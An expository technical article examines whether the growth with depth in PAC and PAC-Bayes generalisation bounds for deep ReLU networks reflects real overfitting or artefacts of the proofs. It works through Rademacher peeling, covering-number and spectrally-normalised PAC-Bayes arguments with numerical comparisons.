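# Depth in PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks: real overfitting or an artefact of the proofs

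## Generalisation bounds and the ways they can depend on depth

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the error of a trained model on new data. Most such bounds for deep neural networks get weaker as a network gains layers, even though the measured error often does not get worse. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two classes. When they went from one hidden layer to three, their bound on the error rose from 0.161 to 0.201, while the measured test error fell from 0.018 to 0.013. Perhaps deeper networks are more prone to overfitting, and this task was too easy to show it. Or perhaps the bound grows because of the methods used to prove it.

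### Networks, errors and the gap

A feed-forward network passes an input x through L layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, and between layers a fixed function σ acts on every entry. The usual choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Written out, the network computes

f(x) = W_L σ( … W₂ σ(W₁x) … ).

The depth L is the number of weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. The width h is the largest number of rows or columns in any of these matrices. For classification, the network outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

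The training data are n examples, each an input with its correct label, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Training error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same distribution, which in practice people estimate on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Most networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to lower a loss on a handful of examples.

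A larger gap between training error and error on new data does not always mean a worse network. Suppose a shallow network makes 10% errors in training and 12% on new data, while a deep one makes 0% and 8%. The deep network has a gap of 8 points rather than 2, but it predicts new data more accurately. Overfitting here means fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on new data worse. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) uses the word more literally, to mean only a closer fit than one should expect, and calls overfitting benign when the predictions stay accurate.

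Most bounds share a form that goes back to Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework of 1984. In the general version that Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, set out, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set:

|test error − training error| ≤ C / n^α.

Here δ is the chance of drawing a training set for which the guarantee fails, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often one half. C is the capacity, a measure of how complex the learning method or the data are, and depth enters the bound through it. A bound of 1 or more on an error rate is vacuous, since every classifier satisfies it.

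### The Rademacher bound

A generalisation bound needs no capacity term for a network fixed before seeing the data. The network's training error is an average over n independent trials, so it is within roughly 1/√n of the test error. This argument fails for a trained network, because training selects the network for its good results on the same examples.

The classical solution is uniform convergence, which means proving that training and test error are close for every function in a hypothesis class F at once, for instance all networks with weights below a given size. The guarantee then holds whichever function in F training produces, but it must also cover the function with the largest gap between training and test error.

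Rademacher complexity measures that price. Attach a random sign ε_i, plus or minus one with equal chance, to each training point, and look for the function in F whose outputs best match the signs. The complexity is the average quality of the match:

R(F) = average over signs of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i) ].

A class with only one function scores 0, while a class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every sign pattern on the sample scores 1, the maximum.

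For classifiers with several labels, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, state the standard result as follows. Fix a number γ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ training margin error at γ + 2R(F_γ) + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin of an example is the score of its correct label minus the next best score. The margin error counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer with a margin above γ as 0, and it falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. Applying this rule to each network in F gives the class of functions F_γ. The last term doesn't depend on the network and is about 0.016 at n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, so depth can affect the guarantee only through the fit to the training data and R(F_γ).

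### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory uses averages over random networks instead of the single worst function. One chooses a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior, without using the training data. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. Q is often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Each prediction uses weights newly drawn from Q.

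Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the version that has become standard. For n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(q̂ ‖ q) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

On the left, q̂ is the average training error of networks from Q and q is their average test error. The small kl compares two coins with biases a and b using the formula kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)), which is zero when a = b and grows as a and b move apart. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q's density over P's. Maurer interprets it as the information gained, normally from the sample, in specialising from P to Q.

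The proof starts from the fact that, for any fixed network, the average of exp(n · kl(training error ‖ test error)) over training sets is at most 2√n. Replacing the average over P with an average over Q adds a term of exactly KL(Q‖P), and Markov's inequality turns the statement about averages into one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

To use the theorem, one finds the largest q that the inequality allows. This has no simple formula, so Dziugaite and Roy compute it numerically. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) notes that Pinsker's inequality, kl(a‖b) ≥ 2(a−b)², gives a simpler bound, in which q is at most q̂ plus the square root of half the theorem's right-hand side. This bound is much looser when training error is near zero. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, no training errors and a KL divergence of 500, the exact inversion gives a test error of at most 0.050, while the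 square-root form gives 0.159.

The depth L does not appear explicitly in the theorem, but it can affect the bound through the KL divergence, which is a sum of one term per layer if P and Q treat the layers as independent. Suppose the KL divergence of 500 comes from five layers that contribute 100 each. With ten such layers it would be 1,000, and the exact bound would rise from 0.050 to 0.096. The guarantee applies to random networks drawn from Q, not to the single network that SGD returned, so a bound and a test error shown side by side, as in the digits example, do not describe quite the same classifier.

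### Norms and margins

Many bounds define the class F by limiting the size of each weight matrix, and the way size is measured greatly affects how the bound depends on depth. Take the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). It stretches the vector (0, 1) to length 4 and no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 4. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √(9 + 16) = 5.

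The Frobenius norm of a matrix is always at least as large as its spectral norm. The two are equal when the matrix has rank one, meaning it preserves only one independent direction, and Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that the difference grows with the rank. The difference multiplies over many layers. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √2. Ten of them in a row still leave the input unchanged, and the product of their spectral norms is still 1, but the product of their Frobenius norms is 32. For ReLU networks, the product of spectral norms is also an upper limit on how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit.

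Norms alone cannot measure the complexity of a classifier, though. Multiplying one weight matrix of a ReLU network by 10 makes every score and every norm product ten times larger but changes no predicted labels. Training loss has the same defect because, as Peleg and Hein note, once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the weights drives the usual loss to zero without changing the classifier. Multiplying the matrix by 10 also makes the margins ten times larger, so the norm product divided by the margin does not change. This ratio appears in margin bounds because the charging rule above has slope 1/γ and the upper bounds on R(F_γ) are inversely proportional to γ.

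Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The product of spectral norms kept rising during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the rise.

Requiring a margin also excludes detail that has no practical effect. The VC dimension, an older measure of capacity, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin take a family of two-layer networks with a single adjustable weight and add an arbitrarily small sine ripple to the ReLU, which raises the VC dimension from a small constant to infinity. A ripple of height 0.0001 is too small to produce a margin of 1, even though it can flip the labels of any number of points.

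### Three questions about depth

People who ask whether bounds grow with depth may have any of three things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

A generalisation bound can grow with the depth L even when the norms stay fixed. Suppose inputs have length at most 1 and every layer has a Frobenius norm of at most 1. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) starts from an earlier bound that scales as 2^L/√n for this class, where n is the number of training examples. With ten layers, and ignoring constants, it takes about a million examples to bring that bound down to 1. The explicit depth factor 2^L arises because the proof peels off the layers one at a time. The paper reduces this factor to √L for the same class. Whether a bound must grow with L at fixed norms can be settled without training a network, because the question concerns only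 the class and what can be proved about it.

A bound that doesn't contain L can still grow with depth if the norms or the KL divergence of trained networks grow with L. This is implicit depth dependence. Golowich and colleagues note that their own depth-free result can have this problem, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer is enough to give a factor of 2^L. The identity matrices above show how easily this happens, because any matrix that preserves the length of vectors along four or more orthogonal directions has a Frobenius norm of at least 2. Determining whether such growth occurs in practice requires measuring trained networks or proving something about the solutions that training reaches.

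Whether the generalisation gap of trained networks grows with depth L can be tested without any bound, by training networks of several depths and comparing their errors. The results depend on the setting. Peleg and Hein found that extra depth reduced test accuracy in networks that perfectly fitted very small training sets. In matrix factorisation, a simpler model that multiplies several matrices with no ReLU between them, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reports that solutions drawn at random generalise better as depth increases.

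Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Removing √L from a theorem does not show that deep networks avoid overfitting. Nor can we conclude, when test error stays flat across depths, that anyone could have proved a bound that does not grow with depth.

### Capacity to overfit and actual overfitting

An upper bound can grow with depth even when the quantity it bounds does not. Golowich and colleagues give an example with "ultra-thin" networks, in which the first layer is a weight vector and every later layer is a single number. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, so the chain collapses into one ReLU unit with one weight vector. If the product of all the norms is at most M, the true complexity is of order M/√n at any depth. The 2^L theorem also applies to these networks, but at L = 10 its bound is about a thousand times larger.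 All of that growth comes from the proof, because networks of depth 10 compute the same functions as networks of depth 1.

A matching lower bound rules out slack of this kind, and Rademacher complexity has one. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin state that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected worst gap in a class is at most twice its Rademacher complexity and at least half that complexity minus a term of order 1/√n. So if the Rademacher complexity of a class actually rises with L, some function in the deeper class has a larger gap. The VC dimension of ReLU networks does rise with L, since its largest value for networks with p weights has upper and lower bounds of order pL, up to logarithms.

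Such a result doesn't show whether training ever finds the bad function. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units on digit images with random labels. It reached almost zero training error but was wrong on about half of new images, because the labels were random. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, generalised well. Both runs used the same function class, with the same capacity to overfit, but only the run on random labels overfitted, so no number that depends only on the class can distinguish them.

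The distinction holds even for a learner that does not use SGD. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. If a small network of width h₀ and depth L₀ could have produced the labels without noise, the error of the random pick falls at a rate of about h₀L₀hL/n. The VC dimension of the full class is of order h²L². With h = 1,000, L = 10, h₀ = 10 and L₀ = 3, h₀L₀hL is 300,000 and h²L² is 100 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. Weights that imitate the small network take up so much of the space that the random pick usually lands on them. The rate is still linear in L, the depth of the large network, but the theorem is an upper bound, so this remaining factor could be loose.

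Another response is to measure the complexity of each trained network separately. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) bound the generalisation gap by a sum over layers, where each layer's term depends on how many directions its features use. A deeper network adds terms to the sum, but the total need not grow with L. In their experiments it often fell as models grew, because many layers used very few directions.

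If the growth with L is an artefact of the proof, it should be possible to prove a bound with a smaller power of L for the same class under the same norm limits. A lower bound that grows with L rules this out for the class, but it shows only that real overfitting is possible. Evidence that deeper networks do overfit has to come from trained networks whose test error rises with L while width, data, training method and, above all, training error stay the same.

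Training error matters because deep networks can also fail by being hard to train. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports that test loss can rise again with depth in narrow networks and is much steadier in wide ones. A rise in test loss could mean overfitting, but if training loss rises by the same amount, the generalisation gap has not changed and the problem is poor optimisation.

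A generalisation gap that levels off with depth is limited evidence that a bound's growth with depth is an artefact of the proof. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) reports that both the gap and the test accuracy of ResNets, networks whose layers add small corrections to their input, level off as layers are added. A bound that kept rising over that range would be loose for those networks on those images. It might still be tight for other data, since PAC bounds hold for every distribution, including ones on which depth does harm. Comparing a bound with the measured error at several depths on the same task is more informative. Valle-Pérez and Louis say a good theory should predict how error differs between architectures. If a bound rises with depth L because deeper networks overfit more, it should rank networks of different depth roughly by their measured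 gaps.

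## How norm-based proofs produce a depth factor

The factor 2^L comes from a short induction over layers. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) asked whether limiting the size of the weights, but not the number of units, could guarantee that ReLU networks generalise. They showed that limiting the Frobenius norms was enough. Their bound does not depend on width, but it includes a factor of 2 for each layer, and they left open whether a better proof could remove this dependence on depth.

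### Peeling off one layer at a time

Take a single linear layer first, f(x) = w·x, where the vector w has length at most M. Its Rademacher complexity depends on how well w can match random signs ε_i. Since Σ ε_i (w·x_i) equals w·(Σ ε_i x_i), the best w points in the direction of the vector Σ ε_i x_i, and the match is then M‖Σ ε_i x_i‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The signs are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average and the squared length averages Σ‖x_i‖². This is at most nB² if no input is longer than B. Dividing by n gives

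R ≤ MB/√n.

Only sizes matter here. The number of input coordinates does not appear.

Let M_k be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer k in a network of depth L. The last layer is a single row of weights, so the argument above replaces it with a factor of M_L. This factor multiplies the average, over the random signs ε_i, of the largest value of ‖Σ ε_i σ(W f(x_i))‖, where W is the next matrix down and f stands for all the layers below it.

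The ReLU lets positive factors pass through, since σ(cz) = cσ(z) whenever c ≥ 0. The length of each row w_j of W can therefore move outside:

‖Σ ε_i σ(W f(x_i))‖² = Σ_j ‖w_j‖² ( Σ_i ε_i σ(u_j·f(x_i)) )²,

where u_j is the vector of length 1 that points along w_j. The Frobenius limit caps the sum of the ‖w_j‖² at M_k². The expression is largest when the row with the best match uses up the whole allowance and every other row is zero. For this purpose a layer with a thousand units is no worse than a layer with one, which is why the bound doesn't contain the width.

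That leaves a single unit with a ReLU around it. A standard result, the contraction inequality, removes the ReLU at the price of a factor 2. The unit is then linear, and its weights come out as in the one-layer case. Writing E for the average over signs and sup for the largest value over the class, the whole step is

E sup ‖Σ ε_i σ(W f(x_i))‖ ≤ 2 M_k · E sup ‖Σ ε_i f(x_i)‖.

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, with one layer fewer, so the step can start again. A network of depth L has L − 1 layers with a ReLU, and the induction ends with

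R ≤ 2^(L−1) · M₁M₂⋯M_L · B/√n.

The theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues has an extra √2 for Frobenius norms, and later papers usually round the power up to 2^L. Some versions look worse than they are. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives a factor of 4 per layer, but this factor is in the capacity C, and the bound has the form √(C/n), so the square root reduces each 4 to a 2.

### Where the factor 2 comes from

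The contraction inequality has two versions. If a function φ has slope at most 1, then applying φ to every output does not increase the average of sup Σ ε_i f(x_i). If the sum is replaced by its absolute value |Σ ε_i f(x_i)|, and φ(0) = 0, then applying φ increases the average by at most a factor of 2. Peeling needs absolute values because the length of a vector doesn't depend on the sign of its entries.

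The factor of 2 comes from bounding an absolute value. For a class that contains the zero function, the largest absolute match with random signs is at most the best positive match plus the best negative match. Random signs are symmetric, so both terms have the same average, and their sum averages twice that amount.

A linear class would not need this doubling. If the class contains w, it also contains −w, so the positive and negative matches are equally good. The ReLU breaks this symmetry because σ(−z) is not −σ(z). For activations that do satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound without the exponential factor, with a limit on the sum of absolute weights into each unit.

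Golowich and colleagues say the factor of 2 in the contraction step is unavoidable in general for ReLU networks. A small example from Neyshabur and colleagues shows the difficulty. It has three training points and a class whose output patterns are all the mixtures of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Multiplying the outputs by the signs (+, +, −) and adding them gives a score of zero for every function in the class. A further layer whose absolute weights sum to 1 can form half the difference of the two patterns, (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0), with a score of 0.5 on the same signs. The Rademacher complexity rises by a twelfth, even though the new layer has norm 1.

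So an induction that uses only the complexity of the layers below must multiply the bound by a fixed factor above 1 at each step, which makes the bound grow exponentially with depth. This rules out one proof strategy, but it does not show that the complexity of deep ReLU networks really grows that fast.

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, obtains a constant of 1 for the ReLU by comparing with a larger class that contains both h and |h| for every function h. Truong concludes that depth drops out for such networks. This conclusion calls for some caution because the larger class moves the penalty out of the constant without removing it, and the next step down must also cover the added functions.

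### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues keep the 2 but change what it multiplies. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality (the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential) gives

nR ≤ (1/λ) ln E sup exp(λ Σ ε_i f(x_i)).

They then peel inside the exponential. Their lemma covers any function g that is non-negative, convex and increasing:

E sup g( ‖Σ ε_i σ(W f(x_i))‖ ) ≤ 2 · E sup g( M_k ‖Σ ε_i f(x_i)‖ ).

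The proof uses the same steps as before. It puts the whole norm in one row, then removes the absolute value using g(|z|) ≤ g(z) + g(−z), which adds a factor of 2. The contraction inequality without absolute values then adds no further factor. But the norm M_k is now inside g, while the factor of 2 remains outside.

With g(z) = exp(λz), each layer adds a fixed amount, ln 2/λ, to the quantity of interest instead of doubling it as in ordinary peeling. This is because 2·exp(λz) = exp(λ(z + ln 2/λ)).

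After all the layers the bound reads

nR ≤ (1/λ) ln( 2^L · E exp(λZ) ) = L ln 2/λ + (1/λ) ln E exp(λZ),

where Z = M‖Σ ε_i x_i‖ and M is the product M₁M₂⋯M_L. Only Z is still random, and it involves nothing but the inputs and the signs. Write S for M√(Σ‖x_i‖²). The average of Z is at most S, by the one-layer calculation. Flipping one sign changes Z by at most 2M‖x_i‖, and a standard concentration result then shows that Z stays as close to its average as a Gaussian variable with variance S² would. This gives

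nR ≤ S + L ln 2/λ + λS²/2.

The number λ is free. A large λ makes the layers cheap but inflates the last term, which pays for the fluctuations of Z, and a small λ does the opposite. The best choice is λ = √(2 ln 2 · L)/S, which makes the two terms equal, with a sum of S√(2 ln 2 · L). Since S is at most MB√n, dividing by n yields Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

R ≤ B · (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) · M₁M₂⋯M_L / √n.

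With ten layers, norms of 1 and inputs of length 1, the bound now falls to 1 with about 22 examples instead of about a million.

The depth factor scales as g⁻¹(2^L), so a function g that grows faster than the exponential would shrink it further. But the proof also has to control the average of g(‖Σ ε_i x_i‖), and Golowich and colleagues point out that this is hard for any g steeper than an exponential. Their bounds that contain no L use a different idea, replacing one layer with a simpler matrix.

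The trick also works for other norms. If M_k bounds the sum of absolute weights into each unit, and B bounds the size of each input coordinate, the depth factor becomes 2√(L + 1 + ln d), where d is the number of input coordinates. This version doesn't require the property σ(cz) = cσ(z), so it covers activations other than the ReLU.

The lemma is still a standard tool. *Data-Driven Deep MIMO Detection* (2026) uses it for a system of many small linked networks that separates signals in multi-antenna radio. But a recent peeling bound for networks with low-rank weights, discussed in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), again contains an exponential factor. The paper that introduced the bound conjectures that a more careful analysis would remove this factor.

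### Covering numbers and the power 3/2

Bartlett and colleagues obtained a polynomial factor in the same year without peeling. They counted how many networks in the class give meaningfully different outputs on the training inputs. Each network's outputs on all these inputs form a table, and a cover at scale ε is a finite list of tables such that every network's table lies within ε of one on the list. The logarithm of the list's length measures the capacity of the class, and the Rademacher complexity grows roughly as the square root of this logarithm.

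For one layer, let b be a limit on the sum of the lengths of the rows of W, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the summed squared lengths of the layer's inputs. The layer's output is a scaled average of very simple pieces, each of which uses a single non-zero weight. Draw k of these pieces at random and average them. If k is about b²‖X‖²/ε², at least one possible draw lands within ε of the true output. There are at most (2h²)^k draws, so the logarithm of the list's length is at most about

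(b²‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2h²).

Halving the permitted error makes this logarithm four times larger.

For a whole network, one approximates the first layer, feeds the approximation into the second layer, approximates again, and so on. The lengths of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. The later layers can amplify an error made at layer i by at most the product of their spectral norms, and the errors from all the layers add up at the output.

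The depth factor comes from dividing the permitted error among the L layers. If the layers are alike, each may cause 1/L of the total. Reducing a layer's error by a factor of L makes its logarithm L² times larger, and adding the L logarithms gives a factor of L³. Taking the square root gives L^(3/2).

When the layers differ, Bartlett and colleagues give each a share in proportion to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3), where s_i is the spectral norm of layer i. This minimises the total, and up to constants and logarithms the result is

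R ≲ (B/√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · [ Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

They describe their bound as free of any explicit dependence on the number of layers, apart from logarithms, sums and products. But the sum has L terms, and Golowich and colleagues show that none of them can be small. The sum of a matrix's row lengths is at least its Frobenius norm, which is at least its spectral norm. Every ratio b_i/s_i is therefore at least 1, and the bound is at least of order

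s₁s₂⋯s_L · B√(L³/n).

The bound has an explicit depth factor of L^(3/2). With a norm product of 1, it becomes vacuous once L reaches the order of n^(1/3), which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples. Most matrices have a norm ratio far above the minimum. The h-by-h identity, for example, has a ratio of h, so the bound also depends on width through the norms.

The last factor of the bound can fall below the floor only if b_i limits the difference between a weight matrix and a reference matrix fixed in advance. For ResNets, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity as the reference. If each of 100 layers has a spectral norm of 1 and differs from the identity by 0.01 in the norm that b_i limits, the last factor is 10, compared with a floor of 1,000.

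Applying the theorem to a trained network introduces another √L. The proof fixes the norm limits before training, but ordinary training does not enforce them. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem to a grid of possible limits and require all the resulting guarantees to hold at once. With a separate grid for each layer, the number of combinations grows exponentially with L, which adds a term of order √(L/n), up to logarithms.

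For n = 50,000, a margin of 1, δ = 0.05 and all norms equal to 1, this term in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is about 0.11 at L = 10 and 0.41 at L = 100. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* finds the same additional √L when it makes this conversion for the low-rank bound. This factor is unrelated to how well deep networks can fit noise. The Frobenius bounds can avoid it because they depend on the norms only through their product, so a grid over one number is enough.

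### The three bounds side by side

The table assumes n = 50,000 training examples, inputs of length 1, and a product of layer norms equal to 1. These are Frobenius norms for the two peeling bounds and spectral norms for the covering bound. The last row gives the value for a single linear layer, which is also the right order for the "ultra-thin" networks of Golowich and colleagues at any depth.

| Bound | Formula | L = 10 | L = 100 |
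|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 2^L/√n | 4.6 | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Bartlett and colleagues, floor without constants | √(L³/n) | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Golowich and colleagues | (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1)/√n | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| Single linear layer | 1/√n | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

Going from 10 layers to 100 multiplies the bound of Golowich and colleagues by 2.7 and the covering floor by 32. The middle rows should be compared by this growth rather than by their levels, because the figures for Golowich and colleagues include every constant, while the covering floor leaves out a factor of 72 · ln(2h) · ln n. That factor is about 5,900 for a network of width 1,000, so the full covering bound is already in the hundreds at ten layers.

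The error guarantee multiplies the Rademacher complexity figures in the table by 2/γ, where γ is the margin. A network with norm products of 1 cannot produce scores larger than 1 on these inputs, so its margin is at most 1. At that margin, the bound of Golowich and colleagues adds 0.04 to the training margin error with ten layers and 0.11 with a hundred. At a margin of 0.1, it adds 0.42 and 1.14, so the guarantee for a hundred layers is vacuous.

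### The growth that the norms carry

If every layer instead has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product of the norms at L = 10 is 1,024, and the bound of Golowich and colleagues rises from 0.021 to about 22. At L = 100 the bound is about 7 × 10²⁸. Their proof removed the explicit exponential dependence on depth, but the bound still grows exponentially through the product of the norms.

The product of the layers' Frobenius norms stays bounded as depth increases only if the norms become very small on average. In a 100-layer network, for example, a product of at most 10 requires a geometric mean of at most 1.023. Golowich and colleagues themselves call the assumption of a bounded product quite restrictive in practice.

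Weight decay, the usual way to keep weights small during training, penalises the sum of all squared weights rather than the product of the layers' norms. Neyshabur and colleagues note that one can always rescale the layers of a ReLU network to have equal Frobenius norms without changing the function. After this rescaling, a sum of 40 means a norm of 2 per layer in a ten-layer network and 1 per layer in a forty-layer network, so the product is 1,024 in the first network and 1 in the second. If the sum instead grows by 4 with each layer, the product for L layers is 2^L.

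The choice of norm matters as much as the power of L. Suppose each layer is the 4-by-4 identity, which has a Frobenius norm of 2, a spectral norm of 1 and row lengths that sum to 4. Including constants and logarithms, the covering bound is about 900 at L = 10 and 29,000 at L = 100. The bound of Golowich and colleagues is much smaller at L = 10 but many orders of magnitude larger at L = 100. All four values are vacuous, but a bound with a worse explicit depth factor can still grow more slowly on a given family of networks.

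The covering bound is tighter than the 2^L bound in deep networks but can be looser in shallow, wide ones, so *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (He and Tao, 2020) is wrong to call it strictly tighter. For a two-layer network consisting of the 100-by-100 identity followed by one output unit whose weight vector has length 1, 2^L times the product of Frobenius norms is 40, whereas the covering expression is 107 even without its constants.

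For networks with limited Frobenius norms, Golowich and colleagues reduced the depth factor from 2^L to √L without changing the class or the norms. The difference therefore came entirely from the earlier proof, which applied the contraction inequality outside the exponential. At ten layers, this made the bound more than a hundred times larger. The remaining √L may also be an artefact, since Golowich and colleagues can remove it by accepting a slower rate in n.

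The L^(3/2) in the covering bound is partly an artefact too. The bound's depth factor falls to L^(3/2) only when the row lengths of each matrix sum to its spectral norm, which means every matrix has a single non-zero row. Frobenius and spectral norms are then equal, so the peeling argument applies with the same norm product and gives √L. This comparison fails for matrices of higher rank, because switching to Frobenius norms can itself add a factor exponential in depth.

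The norm product appears in all three bounds. Lower bounds by Bartlett and colleagues and by Golowich and colleagues show that a product of this kind is generally unavoidable when only norms limit the class, so better peeling cannot remove it. Its effect on a real network depends on the weights that training produces, and He and Tao warn that these norms may grow with model size.

Analyses of training have a similar problem. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports that earlier work on networks close to their initial weights usually has a factor of e^O(L), because the proofs must bound how much successive layers can amplify a change.

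## How PAC-Bayes proofs produce a depth factor

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a bound for ReLU networks with the same product of spectral norms as the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and the same explicit factor of L^(3/2). The PAC-Bayes proof averages over networks with random noise in their weights, but this does not make the bound grow more slowly with depth, because the proof still uses a worst-case estimate of what the noise does to the output.

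### From noisy networks to the trained network

The posterior in this proof is the trained network with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. The prior is a Gaussian with the same σ, centred at zero. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ²:

KL = ( ‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F² ) / (2σ²),

where ‖W_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer i. Larger noise makes the KL divergence smaller but disturbs the predictions more, so the best choice is the largest σ that the margin can absorb.

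A lemma about margins turns the guarantee for noisy networks into one for the trained network. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 at every possible input. Throw away all other draws of the noise. The remaining ones change the difference between two scores by less than γ/2. So if the trained network misclassifies a new input, every remaining noisy network has a margin below γ/2 there. In the other direction, if a noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the trained network has a margin below γ. Throwing away draws raises the KL divergence to at most 2(KL + 1), and the result is

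test error ≤ training margin error at γ + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The margin error here counts every training example with a margin of γ or less as a full error.

### How far the noise can move the output

Let U_i be the noise added to W_i, and write s_i and t_i for the spectral norms of W_i and U_i. The perturbation lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues covers noise with t_i ≤ s_i/L in every layer and inputs of length at most B:

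change in output ≤ e · B · s₁s₂⋯s_L · ( t₁/s₁ + … + t_L/s_L ).

The proof is an induction. Let Δ_i be the change in the output of layer i. At the next layer, the weights stretch the change that has already built up, and the new noise acts on the signal itself:

Δ_{i+1} ≤ (s_{i+1} + t_{i+1}) Δ_i + t_{i+1} · B s₁s₂⋯s_i.

The ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the proof can ignore it. Noise increases each layer's stretch by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L. Across all L layers, these factors multiply to less than e, so this part of the argument contributes only a constant factor.

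To choose σ, rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β, which does not change the function. With probability at least one half, the noise matrices in all L layers have spectral norms of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)), where h is the width. Inserting this into the lemma and requiring a change of at most γ/4 gives

σ = γ / ( 42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4Lh)) ),

and therefore

KL = 882 · L² · B² · β^(2L−2) · h ln(4Lh) · ( ‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F² ) / γ².

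The power of β is the product of spectral norms, which appears because noise in one layer passes through all the others. The L² appears because L layers share one margin. The noise in each layer may use only 1/L of that margin, so σ must be L times smaller, and the KL divergence scales with 1/σ². The sum of Frobenius norms has L terms because the KL divergence of independent noise adds up over layers. If the layers are alike, multiplying L² by this sum gives a factor of L³, which becomes L^(3/2) under the square root in the bound. The covering proof reaches the same power of L in the same way.

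This proof avoids the extra √L that the covering bound has on trained networks. It still needs a grid of values for β, because the prior's σ depends on β, but β is a single number, so the grid adds only a logarithm of L. The Frobenius norms need no grid, since a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once.

The constants are large, however. With n = 50,000, h = 1,000, inputs of length 1, a margin of 1, and weight matrices with spectral and Frobenius norms of 1 (the most favourable case), the bound is about 1,700 at L = 10 and about 60,000 at L = 100. The permitted noise at L = 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.00002.

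Ignoring constants and logarithms, the VC dimension gives a bound of √(L²h²/n). Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that, if the norm product times B is no larger than the margin, their bound is smaller only when the stable rank of the weight matrices (the squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm) is well below h/L. At a width of 1,000, that means well below 100 for ten layers and well below 10 for a hundred. A matrix of that width with independent Gaussian entries has a stable rank of about 250, so the weights must be much more structured than random ones, especially in deeper networks.

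### Which steps assume the worst direction

The induction assumes that every layer stretches the accumulated change by its full spectral norm. This requires the change to leave each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) calls this a naive approximation that would be accurate only if the singular values of all the matrices aligned. The proof makes the same assumption about the signal before it reaches the layer where the noise enters.

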